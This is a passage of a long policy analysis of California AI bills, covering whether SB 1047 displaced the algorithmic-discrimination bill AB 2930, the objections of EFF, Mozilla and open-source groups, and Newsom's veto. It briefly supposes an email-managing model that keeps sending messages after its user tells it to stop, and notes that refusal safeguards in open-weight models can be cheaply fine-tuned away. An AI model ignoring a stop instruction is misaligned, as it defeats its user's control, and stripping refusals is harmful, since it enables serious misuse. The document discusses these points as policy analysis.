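There is no good evidence that SB 1047 caused any bill on discrimination or work to fail. The most plausible candidate is AB 2930, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on algorithmic discrimination, which failed in the last minutes of the 2024 session. But AB 2930 had opponents in many more industries than SB 1047 did. Two bills similar to AB 2930 had failed before SB 1047 existed, and a successor stalled a year after SB 1047's veto.

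### What displacement would look like

If SB 1047 displaced another bill, there should be some evidence of it. For example, a senator might have decided to vote for only one tough AI bill that year. A committee might have postponed a hearing on hiring software to make room for SB 1047, or a legislator's staff might have neglected another bill while negotiating over SB 1047. A union might have stopped lobbying against biased software because SB 1047 took up its time. In each case, the other bill must also have had a realistic chance of passing without SB 1047.

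Some evidence of displacement would be hard to find, because legislators rarely announce when they trade one bill for another, and a bill that nobody wrote leaves no record. Failing to find any therefore makes displacement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### How AB 2930 would have worked

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 on 15 February 2024, eight days after Wiener introduced SB 1047. It concerned automated decision tools, which are AI systems that make important decisions about people or are a substantial factor in making them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 2 July, listed housing, employment, education, financial services and parts of the criminal justice system among the areas the bill covered.

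AB 2930, unlike SB 1047, would have covered the small vendor whose résumé-screening program rejects applicants by race. The vendor would have had to write an impact assessment before selling the program and every year afterwards. The assessment would have described the program's purpose, the information it used, the risk of illegal discrimination and the steps the vendor had taken to reduce that risk. If the assessment showed a reasonable risk of discrimination, the vendor could not have sold the program until it had dealt with the problem.

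An employer that used the program as the vendor intended could have relied on the vendor's assessment. An employer that substantially modified the program would have needed its own assessment, unless it had fewer than 55 employees and its tools had affected fewer than 1,000 people in the previous year.

Before the decision, the applicant would have learned that the employer was using a program and which of her characteristics the program measured. Afterwards, she would have received an explanation of the main factors in the decision and a chance to correct wrong information about herself. If the program alone made the decision, she could have asked for another selection process, and the employer would have had to provide one if technically feasible.

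These notices would have addressed her biggest practical problem under existing law, which was that she might never find out a program had turned her down. But she could not have sued under AB 2930. Regulators and public prosecutors would have enforced it, with penalties of $25,000 per violation in discrimination cases. Prosecutors would first have had to give the company 45 days to fix the violation.

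Like SB 1047, the bill would have made developers test a system before release and hold it back if the risk was too high. But it would have applied to employers, landlords, banks, insurers and hospitals across the state, not just to a handful of developers.

### Who backed it and who fought it

Microsoft and Workday, which sells software for managing employees, supported AB 2930 from the start. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, wrote in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that Workday seemed to have contributed to the first draft and had circulated a confidential model bill to lawmakers around the country.

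The harms-focused groups were less supportive at first. In April, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024) listed only three supporters: the two companies and Secure Justice, an advocacy organization. Another 16 groups, including TechEquity, SEIU California and Oakland Privacy, registered "support if amended". They worried, among other things, that an employer could avoid the bill's requirements by having a person approve the program's recommendations without reviewing them.

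Bauer-Kahan changed the bill to meet some of these requests. It now covered tools that were a "substantial" factor in a decision, not only a "controlling" one, and it barred developers from releasing discriminatory tools. Consumer Reports and several allies moved to full support, while Microsoft and Workday withdrew their support. Bauer-Kahan later said in Pluribus News' *Q&A* that the changes matched what she had always intended, and that losing the companies' support over them was "actually fascinating to me".

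The opponents of AB 2930 were mostly businesses that would have had to comply with it. Twenty-eight organizations registered opposition in April, including associations of bankers, realtors, hotels and life insurers. Later, nearly 100 companies opposed the bill, including Blue Shield of California, the dating company Bumble and the drugmaker Pfizer, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Few of these opponents would have been much affected by SB 1047, so they would probably have opposed AB 2930 just as strongly in a year without it.

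EFF also opposed AB 2930, the session's main bill on discrimination. The Assembly committee recorded that opposition three weeks after EFF complained that SB 1047 pulled attention away from harms "directly before us", which included discrimination. EFF called AB 2930 a "one-size-fits all" answer to a problem that was too complex for a single set of standards. EFF could want lawmakers to deal with discrimination and still think this bill would do it badly, but it is very unlikely to have meant that SB 1047 was keeping Californians from getting AB 2930.

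By July, ACLU California Action had also joined the opponents of AB 2930, so its absence from SB 1047's lists of supporters and opponents doesn't mean that it was busy getting AB 2930 passed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee did not print the group's reasons for opposing AB 2930.

The two bills also shared supporters. By July, Economic Security California Action, one of SB 1047's sponsors, had moved from conditional to full support for AB 2930, the bill that SB 1047 had supposedly displaced.

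SEIU California comes closest to being an ally that AB 2930 lost to SB 1047, but a disagreement over AB 2930's text is a likelier explanation. The union conditionally supported AB 2930 in April, had registered support for SB 1047 by June, and was missing from AB 2930's list of supporters in July. In April its coalition had asked Bauer-Kahan to leave the management of existing workers out of AB 2930 because it thought that subject needed different rules, and in July the California Nurses Association was still asking for much the same thing. SEIU was again backing Bauer-Kahan when she announced the next version in 2025.

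### How it shrank and failed

AB 2930 passed the Assembly 50–14. On 15 August, the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment, removing housing, health care, financial services, and state and local agencies from its scope. The committee also removed the Attorney General's power to enforce it. The bill would still have covered the résumé-screening program, but KQED noted that two state agencies were already drafting rules expected to curb such discrimination. The narrowed bill would therefore have added less than its supporters had hoped.

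The last version of AB 2930 is dated 28 August, the day the Assembly passed SB 1047. Three days later, the Senate moved AB 2930 to its inactive file at Senator Thomas Umberg's request, and it stayed there. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the move came about 15 minutes before the Legislature adjourned.

Bauer-Kahan decided to withdraw the bill. She told Pluribus News that after two years of work she was still trying to settle some definitions "at the 11th hour", and that she didn't want to pass "a messy bill that needed a lot of fixing". She particularly wanted to clarify whether a tool's maker or the company using it should have to test it. The bill's history supports her account. Its enforcing agency changed from the Civil Rights Department in April to mainly the California Privacy Protection Agency in June, and back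 to the Civil Rights Department by the end of August. *Landmark AI Discrimination Bill Stalls Out in California Legislature*, a law firm's account on JD Supra, also said that lawmakers could not agree on a final version.

She did not mention SB 1047 as a cause of the defeat, even when the interviewer brought up its veto, though a bill's author has reasons to describe a defeat as a decision to get things right. Industry pressure clearly contributed.

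Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was rewriting her own bill, AB 2930, in the same weeks that her committee strengthened SB 1047. The best argument for displacement is that this overlap left her less time for AB 2930. Any harm to AB 2930 should show in its 24 June version, but that version moved several groups from conditional to full support.

She also said that many people hadn't engaged constructively until they saw that the bill had momentum. Some technology lobbyists may have been too busy with SB 1047 to negotiate earlier, but it is at least as likely that, as she more or less said, they saw no point in negotiating over a bill they expected to fail.

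AB 2930 also does not appear to have lost a vote or a hearing to SB 1047. Both passed the Assembly by similar margins. In mid-August they were before different committees in different houses, and both came out weaker, whereas a trade between them should have helped one at the other's expense. The Senate finished with SB 1047 on 29 August and had two more days to take up AB 2930.

### The session's other AI bills

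| Bill | Subject | Outcome in the Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Summaries of the data used to train generative AI | Passed |
| SB 942 | Free tools for detecting AI-generated content | Passed |
| SB 896 | State agencies' use of generative AI | Passed |
| SB 892 | Standards for government contracts for AI services | Passed |
| AB 2655 | Removal or labeling of election deepfakes by large platforms | Passed |
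| AB 2839 | Deceptive AI content close to an election | Passed |
| AB 2602, AB 1836 | Digital replicas of performers | Passed |
| AB 2885 | A single legal definition of AI | Passed |
| AB 3211 | Labels on AI-generated content | Failed |
| AB 2930 | Discrimination by automated decision tools | Failed |

The Legislature clearly had room for other AI bills, but the table can't show whether one more would have passed without SB 1047, or which bills nobody wrote. A simple count also gives a bill that defines AI the same weight as one that bans discriminatory software.

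Most of the successful bills concerned AI-generated content or the government's use of AI, and none would have required private employers or landlords to test decision tools for bias. This supports Alex Hanna's complaint about discrimination, but not her explanation that lawmakers were preoccupied with existential risk. Bauer-Kahan called the election and sexually explicit deepfake bills "low-hanging fruit". Such bills target obvious wrongdoers and affect fewer businesses, which would make them easier to pass in any year.

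European Union officials advising California lawmakers had singled out three bills, AB 2930, AB 3211 and SB 1047, as key. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the EU's San Francisco office, told CalMatters that together they would achieve most of what the EU's AI Act set out to do. None of them became law that year. It seems more likely that ambitious AI bills had trouble in general than that SB 1047 drew limited support for strict regulation away from the other two, since one might then expect SB 1047 at least to have become law. However, AB 3211 failed despite support from some large technology companies.

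AB 2013 is a less clear case of displacement, because it passed, though without its most relevant part. According to *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ayrapetyan, 2024), it originally required transparency about the training data of all AI systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The final version covered only generative AI, and both houses passed it with no votes against.

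Evelina Ayrapetyan thought this was a serious loss, because the decision systems were already affecting millions of people while SB 1047 dealt with "hypothetical future harms". She also wrote that SB 1047 had taken much of the national spotlight, but she did not blame it for the narrowing of AB 2013. She attributed lawmakers' difficulty with decision systems to the number of sectors that use them, the lawmakers' lack of expertise, and privacy laws that already gave people some protection.

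Eleven days earlier, she had co-signed the letter asking Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013. She evidently thought discrimination was the more pressing problem but that SB 1047 should still become law.

If lawmakers did turn away from decision software, interest in generative AI in general is a more likely cause than concern about catastrophic risk. Several of the bills that passed were about chatbots, image generators and the fakes people make with them, and most of these bills would probably have existed without SB 1047.

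### Do warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part of the crowding-out objection that concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The researchers then asked how worried participants were about various dangers from AI.

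Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about the immediate harms of bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Throughout, they were more concerned about these harms than about catastrophe. If the objection were right about public opinion, reading about catastrophe should have reduced their concern about immediate harms.

The sample was large, and the researchers do not seem to have been partial to the safety groups. Emma Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong essay, criticized the phrase but noted that any bias it revealed would have worked against the finding. The essay concluded that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false, which is a broader claim than the experiments support. Hoes told the University of Zurich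 only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments showed participants only a few headlines, so they would have missed an effect that built up slowly over months of news coverage. More importantly, a survey respondent can say that she is very worried about everything, but a committee chair with one afternoon for hearings or an advocacy group with one lobbyist has to choose. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public indifferent to bias, but they provide almost no evidence about how legislators spend their time.

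A preprint from advocacy and campaign organizations suggests another reason to doubt that talk of extinction crowds out other worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern about AI. This result deserves some caution because organizations that design campaigns have a professional interest in such conclusions. But if it is right, talk of extinction never drew much public concern away from other issues, and a safety group that wants public support would have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

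### After the veto

If SB 1047 stopped AB 2930, similar bills should have done better in years without SB 1047, though this is only a rough test.

| Year | Bill | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AB 2269 | Assembly privacy committee |
| 2023 | AB 331 | Assembly Appropriations Committee |
| 2024 | AB 2930 | Senate floor |
| 2025 | AB 1018 | Senate, without a final vote |

The 2024 bill got further than either of its predecessors, even though SB 1047 was supposedly displacing it that year. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic disrupted the 2020 session and interest in AI grew enormously after 2022.

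Bauer-Kahan announced her third attempt, AB 1018, early in 2025. She had meant her earlier versions as a partnership between the companies that make the tools and the people subject to them. This time, she told Pluribus News, "we're doing this in partnership with civil society". The bill would have required businesses and government agencies to tell people when software was helping to make an important decision about them, and given them a right to correct and appeal it.

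AB 1018 passed the Assembly and two Senate committees, but on 12 September Bauer-Kahan put it off until the following year. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) described this as a pause for further talks, including with the governor's office. By then the bill had more than 70 opponents, according to CalMatters. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to the industry's concerns. StateScoop reported that the Business Software Alliance had led a campaign against the bill. The alliance, under the name BSA, had conditionally supported AB 2930 in April 2024.

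A year after SB 1047, another broad discrimination bill, AB 1018, ran out of time in the Senate. Wiener had a new frontier-model bill, SB 53, before the Legislature in 2025, which could support the argument for displacement. But whatever happened to AB 1018 in 2026, the obstacles people named in 2025 were the same kind as before: many industries objected, and the governor's support was uncertain.

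Unions separately tried to regulate automated management through SB 7, which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored and Senator Jerry McNerney carried. The bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, from hiring to promotion, for contractors as well as employees. It passed the Senate 27–10 and the Assembly 45–17, with Wiener voting for it (California Legislature, *SB 7*, 2025). Newsom vetoed it in fall 2025, a few weeks after signing SB 53.

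This sequence best fits the crowding-out objection, because Newsom might have been unwilling to defy the technology industry again after signing SB 53. But SB 7 would also have been costly for employers in every industry, which is reason enough for a business-friendly governor to veto it. His decisions in 2024 don't fit the theory either, since vetoing SB 1047 did not help AB 2930, which never reached him.

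McNerney and the federation returned in 2026 with a narrower bill, SB 947. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) recorded a Senate vote of 29–9. CalChamber led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, and complained of broad definitions and unclear standards. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September.

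From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person has to check the result against other information, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot confirm the result, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the worker written notice that it relied on such a system, and the worker can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, wrote that no other state had a ban like this. The law does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* noted, so an employer could skip the check by claiming that a score was only one factor among several.

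National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* set out what the unions had given up since SB 7. The new law does not cover hiring, promotion or contractors, and the notice comes only after the decision. It will give some protection to a warehouse worker fired because of a productivity score, but none to an applicant whom a résumé program rejects because of her race.

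Newsom signed two other AI bills for workers at the same time. One restricts surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions, and the other requires employers to disclose when automation causes a mass layoff. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reported that industry leaders were warning about the dangers of their own technology, and that President Trump had announced a voluntary safety accord with top technology companies a day earlier. Yet 2026 was the unions' best year on AI since SB 1047, which suggests that warnings about AI's dangers left room for laws on present harms.

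## Objections from civil-liberties and open-source groups

EFF's letter of 26 March 2024 was mostly about SB 1047's wording, as was the letter Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent Wiener on 8 August. Someone who expected AI to help terrorists build a bioweapon within a few years could have agreed with most of both letters, because unclear duties and open-ended state powers are faults in any bill. By the end of August the Legislature had fixed some of these faults, including the criminal penalties, but it had kept the rules on customer records and only partly settled who would be responsible for a model that anyone could download and change.

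### EFF's letter

EFF wrote that asking developers to assess their systems' risks "is good practice and should be standard". But the March version of the bill required developers to report safety incidents, including a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", without defining "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". For example, if a model managing a company's email kept sending messages for an hour after its user told it to stop, an engineer would have had to guess whether an hour was sustained and whether unwanted email was unsafe. EFF also asked who would decide whether an unlisted threat was of "comparable severity" to the listed ones, and by what measure.

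EFF feared that only the richest companies would be able to work out how to comply. This argument was stronger in March, when the bill covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, which could have included a cheap, efficient model. By June, the bill covered a model only if it also cost more than $100 million in computing power, and a company that can spend that much can afford legal advice on how to comply.

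Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee shared some of EFF's concern. They called the language "arguably overly vague" and noted how many of the definitions and standards depended on the word "reasonable". Wiener replied that nobody could yet list every appropriate safety practice because the field was so young. He had left the guidance open on purpose, but promised to keep working on it.

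### Criminal penalties for wrong predictions

Under the March version of the bill, a developer that thought it could rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model made a "positive safety determination" and certified it under penalty of perjury. EFF objected that this punished developers for "failing to predict the future correctly".

The perjury objection overstates the danger to an honest developer. Perjury normally requires knowingly making a false statement. The bill also forgave a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. And no developer had to declare that its model lacked dangerous capabilities. As the Senate Judiciary Committee told the bill's industry opponents, a company that could not rule them out could still train its model under the safety rules.

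But EFF was right that 30 days was short. The period started when training ended, and a model might not reach the public until much later, so many problems would have appeared after the grace period. California law also treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true much like a knowing lie, which is an uncomfortable rule for a forecast about a model that does not exist yet.

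In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the advance determination, which its staff found confusing for the same reason. Perjury now applied instead to a company's certificates that it had complied with the law. These mainly described the company's own conduct, so the June changes had already resolved most of EFF's objection. The August amendments removed perjury altogether.

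### Customer records and shutdowns

EFF's main privacy objection was to the "know your customer" rules, which would have required cloud companies to identify their largest customers and keep records for seven years. Under the June text, the records would have included card or account numbers and the internet address, date and time of each access. Companies would have had to give "appropriate records" to the Attorney General or a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, "upon request".

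Very few customers buy that much computing power, and nearly all of them are companies, so the rule would not have affected someone renting a server for a personal project. But seven years of access logs could show when a company's engineers worked and roughly where. The provision did not mention a warrant or subpoena. It also left unclear what the state could ask for, since "records of actions taken under this section" might mean the customers' data or only proof that the cloud company had followed its procedures.

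Wiener defended the rule at the June hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript. He said that if someone was buying enough cloud space for one of these massive models, the provider "should at least know who's actually making those purchases". This is a good reason for cloud companies to check identities, but it does not explain why the state should be able to see the records on request or why the companies should keep them for seven years.

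The bill also required cloud companies to be able to shut down a customer's model in an emergency. EFF thought the bill was unclear about when officials could demand this, and feared "troublesome government control" over models that people were using lawfully. Under the April text, the Attorney General had to ask a court for a shutdown order, and could get one only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. But the separate requirement for cloud companies did not specify who would decide that there was an emergency.

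### EFF's alternative

EFF asked Wiener to amend the bill "to focus on the creation of CalCompute", a public computing cluster. EFF wanted the state to fund the cluster fully so that it would not depend on the companies it was meant to compete with. It also wanted a way for outsiders to give ongoing advice, to guard against industry capture.

EFF's "support if amended" position was in effect a request for a different bill, and the label made it sound more supportive than it was. The amendments would have removed the safety duties, including the risk assessments that EFF had just called good practice. EFF may have thought the duties were too badly drafted to save, but Wiener could hardly have agreed without giving up the bill's main purpose.

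Oakland Privacy registered the same position in June, but the Assembly committee did not publish its reasons. The group campaigns against surveillance, so it probably objected to the customer records, though this is a guess.

### Responsibility for released models

Mozilla (2024) and its two co-signers supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute. They were concerned about open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies.

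At that time, a developer's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill said only that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", and the three organizations wanted a proper definition. They also thought the bill made developers certify outcomes they could not control. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note.

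The comparison between an AI model and a word processor used to write a ransom note is weak for most critical harms. A kidnapper can write the note by hand, so the word processor adds almost nothing to the crime, whereas SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible. The comparison fits the June text somewhat better than the final one, because the June text covered harm that a model had "enabled", while the final text required the model to have "materially enabled" it.

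The three organizations had a stronger objection to the bill's treatment of modified models. The bill required a developer to test for the risk that other people's versions of its model would cause critical harm. The developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned version unless the extra training reached 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the threshold for covering a new model.

The Assembly committee's staff doubted that this was possible. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. OpenAI said that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, altering a model could take about 65 million times less data than training it. The leak may be inaccurate, and altered behavior is not necessarily dangerous, but the staff's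 point would hold even if the ratio were off by a factor of a thousand.

A company might spend $150 million on a model trained to refuse questions about making pathogens more infectious. If the model stays on the company's servers, the refusals are a real safeguard, and the company can also watch for suspicious accounts. If the company publishes the weights, it has to expect someone to remove the refusals cheaply. It then has to assess whether the model would be dangerous without them, and if so, the bill would not let it publish the weights.

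People worried about bioweapons would say the bill was meant to make companies withhold dangerous models. The open-source groups' best reply is that cautious companies would also withhold safe ones. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported this argument from critics such as Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and investor, who feared that the threat of a lawsuit would discourage large companies from sharing their software with smaller ones. A university laboratory that could not afford to train a covered model might have lost access to one.

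### Openness as outside scrutiny

Mozilla and its co-signers also argued that open models are safer in one respect, because researchers, civil society and regulators can test them more easily. They considered this crucial to protecting civil and human rights.

The argument that open models allow independent scrutiny is persuasive for present harms. A researcher who suspects an open model of racial bias can run thousands of tests on her own copy without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot change that copy during the tests. The Assembly committee's staff agreed that independent experts cannot examine the inner workings of closed tools, but added that people can easily alter open ones for harmful purposes.

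The argument that openness makes problems easier to find is weaker for critical harms, because openness also makes them harder to correct. If outsiders discover that a closed model gives useful help with a biological weapon, its developer can restrict the model for every user. If the model is open, people who have already downloaded it can keep using it.

SB 1047 would have created some outside scrutiny through audits and published safety protocols, but the public would have seen only part of it. The bill would have let companies redact the protocols for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and exempted the auditors' reports from disclosure under the state's public-records law.

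### The phishing email

EFF took its main example from an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that whether a use of AI is safe usually depends on circumstances the model cannot see. A phishing email might tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask her to click on a link. The email is harmless in itself, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. The argument has four steps:

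1. A model knows little more than what its user tells it.
2. A malicious request can look just like an innocent one.
3. The model can therefore refuse all the malicious requests only by refusing the innocent ones too.
4. Refusing both would cost more than it was worth.

All four steps hold for phishing, since few people would want a model that refused to write emails. EFF missed the essay's point when it presented the example as a case of "imprecise language in this bill", because more precise wording would not have given a model any information about what was behind the link.

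The argument applies only partly to the bill's critical harms. A phishing email about a deadline can be the first step in an attack on a power company, and under the June wording someone could have claimed that the model had enabled the attack. The final text required the model to carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" for it, and writing the email does neither. The purpose is much clearer when a user requests code that disables a particular utility's control system. But that user could still be a security consultant testing the utility's defenses, so the argument's second step still partly holds.

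Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. They wrote that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen. Most questions about those tasks would concern ordinary biology, they argued, so a model could reliably avoid helping a bioterrorist only by refusing to help with any bioengineering.

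But SB 1047 did not require developers to be sure. A model could reduce the risk by refusing a small set of especially dangerous requests, which would only modestly inconvenience honest biologists. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in a footnote that refusing to generate any nude images can be a worthwhile trade-off, even though some of those requests are innocent. Refusing some legitimate questions is easier to justify when the alternative might be mass casualties.

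Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for crimes that a model commits with little human supervision, such as breaking into a computer system without being asked, because the user's hidden intentions are not the problem in those cases. The two wrote mainly about misuse and thought their reasoning applied less strongly to other failures, such as accidents.

SB 1047 also put its duties on companies, which can do more than train a model to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was far easier to catch malicious users afterwards by monitoring their queries than to build safety into the model. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the ability to monitor queries, which is a problem for anyone who uses their essay to defend open models. They answered that most defenses belong further downstream anyway, such as email scanners that catch phishing. This works well when good defenses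 exist, but those for an engineered pandemic would include vaccines and controls on laboratory materials, which take much longer to put in place than an email filter.

The essay also supported parts of the bill's approach. It recommended red teaming, in which experts attack a system to learn what it can do, as an early warning of new dangers. It argued that independent groups should lead this work because developers have little reason to look for dangerous uses they cannot prevent. SB 1047's auditors would have had the narrower job of checking whether companies complied with the bill.

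*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, an Effective Altruism Forum reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that blanket statements either way are unhelpful because safeguards sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, such as models that generate child sexual abuse material, so the two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest.

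### What the amendments changed

The table compares the objections with the amended bill the Assembly committee proposed in June and the final text from the end of August.

| Objection | Raised by | June | August | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined "unsafe behavior" | EFF | Phrase gone; an incident must demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Unchanged | Met |
| Open-ended harms of "comparable severity" | EFF | Kept | Kept | Left |
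| Criminal penalties for wrong predictions | EFF | Advance determination dropped, perjury kept for certificates of compliance | Perjury removed | Met |
| Customer records | EFF | Kept, with questions about training instead of deployment | Kept, but no Frontier Model Division to request them | Mostly left |
| Shutdown powers | EFF | Others' modified versions excluded | Limited to models and copies the developer controls | Partly met |
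| Reduce the bill to CalCompute | EFF | Not adopted | CalCompute itself reduced to an unfunded plan | Left |
| Unclear "reasonable assurance" | Mozilla and co-signers | Kept | Replaced by "reasonable care" | Mostly met |
| Responsibility for others' modifications | Mozilla and co-signers | Kept | Narrowed | Partly met |
| State power over computing thresholds | Mozilla and co-signers | Given to the Frontier Model Division | Given to the Division's parent agency, with a board's approval | Left |
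| Narrow definition of open source | Mozilla and co-signers | Kept | Dropped from the bill's main definitions | No longer relevant |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was the most useful one for developers because the new standard concerned their conduct rather than the result. A company that ran the best available tests and missed a danger might have failed to provide reasonable assurance, but it could still show that it had taken reasonable care.

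The bill's new, narrower definition of shutdown addressed open-source developers' concerns more than EFF's. It confirmed that developers did not have to be able to switch off copies of a model on other people's computers, but it did not answer EFF's question about when officials could demand a shutdown.

The August text added a $10 million threshold, so people who spent less than that fine-tuning a covered model would not become responsible for a new one. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the bill's computing threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations, would cost about $30 million. The $10 million threshold would therefore have mattered only once computing prices had fallen by about two-thirds.

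The same figure also appears, probably by mistake, in the definition of a "covered model derivative", which included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this left out the cheap modifications that worried open-source developers most. A court might have rejected that reading, because the bill still required developers to test for the risks of "post-training modifications", which included removing safeguards.

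The objection about thresholds was weaker. Mozilla and its co-signers predicted that startups and academic institutions would soon pass the computing threshold, but the bill covered a new model only if its computing power also cost more than $100 million, and the state agency could not lower that figure. The signers asked for regular updates in consultation with open-source developers, among others, and the June text already required annual updates and input from the open-source community. They also wanted the state to raise the threshold as models proved safe, which the text did not require.

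It is hard to tell how much the two letters influenced the bill. Wiener told KQED that he had made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom during a budget deficit. One of those changes, dropping a new state division, saves money regardless of its effect on privacy. KQED reported that he had taken advice from safety groups, academics, startups and developers, but Anthropic was the only one it named.

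### Whether the groups changed their positions

EFF's representative repeated the group's "support if amended" position at the June hearing. There is no sign that EFF moved to full support or opposition after August, which is unsurprising because the Legislature had not adopted the group's main request.

Mozilla became more hostile to the bill as the text improved. In early August it offered to work with Wiener on changes. Once the bill was on its way to Newsom, Mozilla acknowledged "many of the positive changes" but still objected to the state's power over computing thresholds. It warned that SB 1047 would make AI "less safe" and, without using the word "veto", asked the governor to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks". Mozilla made this statement in its own name, so it does not show what EleutherAI and Hugging Face thought of the final text.

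### Objections that industry shared

Business groups made many of the same criticisms. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in June about vague requirements, criminal liability, the shutdown rule and responsibility for other people's misuse. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", according to Fortune (2024). In a September letter published by the computer and communications trade association CCIA (2024), a coalition argued that the customer-records rule violated privacy and would drive customers away from American cloud companies. The coalition quoted a clause about customers who intended to "deploy" a covered model, although the June amendments had changed "deploy" to "train".

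Industry groups also tended to describe the duties as stricter than they were. A June coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) said developers would have to "guarantee" before training that nobody could misuse their models. The bill required reasonable assurance, and only from developers seeking an exemption before training. EFF similarly exaggerated the criminal penalties but acknowledged the grace period for honest mistakes.

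The groups differed more over what should replace the bill. In a separate joint letter to Newsom in August, published by NetChoice (2024), trade groups called the harms theoretical and wanted laws that held "bad actors directly responsible". Neither EFF nor the three open-source organizations made that claim about the harms in their letters to the Legislature. Mozilla and its co-signers accepted that developers should bear some responsibility, in proportion to what they could control. Mozilla's later appeal for attention to "concrete" risks was closer to the trade groups' position.

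Hugging Face had a commercial reason to object, because it hosts other companies' models and would have had fewer to host if those companies stopped releasing them. EFF had no such commercial reason to defend open models. It also objected to the bill's treatment of customer records, and the Legislature left most of that complaint unaddressed.

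## The veto, and what the groups did on SB 53 a year later

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 resembled some of the harms-focused groups' complaints, but there is little evidence that those groups influenced him. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a much weaker bill by Wiener on the same catastrophic risks. Oakland Privacy, which had supported SB 1047 conditionally, fully supported SB 53. TechEquity, Common Sense Media and the California Labor Federation, none of which appeared on the 2024 committee lists, also registered support. EFF was on neither side.

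### The governor's argument

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It selected them by the computing power and money used to train them. It did not consider whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments, involves critical decision-making or the use of ...". He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law focused on large ones could give the public "a false sense of security".

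The résumé-screening program that cost $200,000 to build is an example of what he meant. A law based on high-risk uses would have covered it because it makes important decisions about people, but SB 1047 would not have, because the program cost too little.

That approach works less well for the blackout. The attacker got his instructions from a general-purpose model that nobody had installed in a power station, and the use became dangerous only when he acted on the answers. To prevent this, someone has to find out what the model can do before anyone knows who will use it. Size is a crude guide to what a model can do, but SB 1047 used it only to decide which developers had to test for the actual risk.

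Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is misleading. The developer of a covered model would have had to test it for critical harms however customers used it, but a company that used the model to summarize its email would have had no safety duties.

His argument about small models was stronger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, described a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. That system almost certainly cost far less than $100 million to train. But while the experiment is a reason to regulate some small models too, it doesn't show that large ones should go unregulated.

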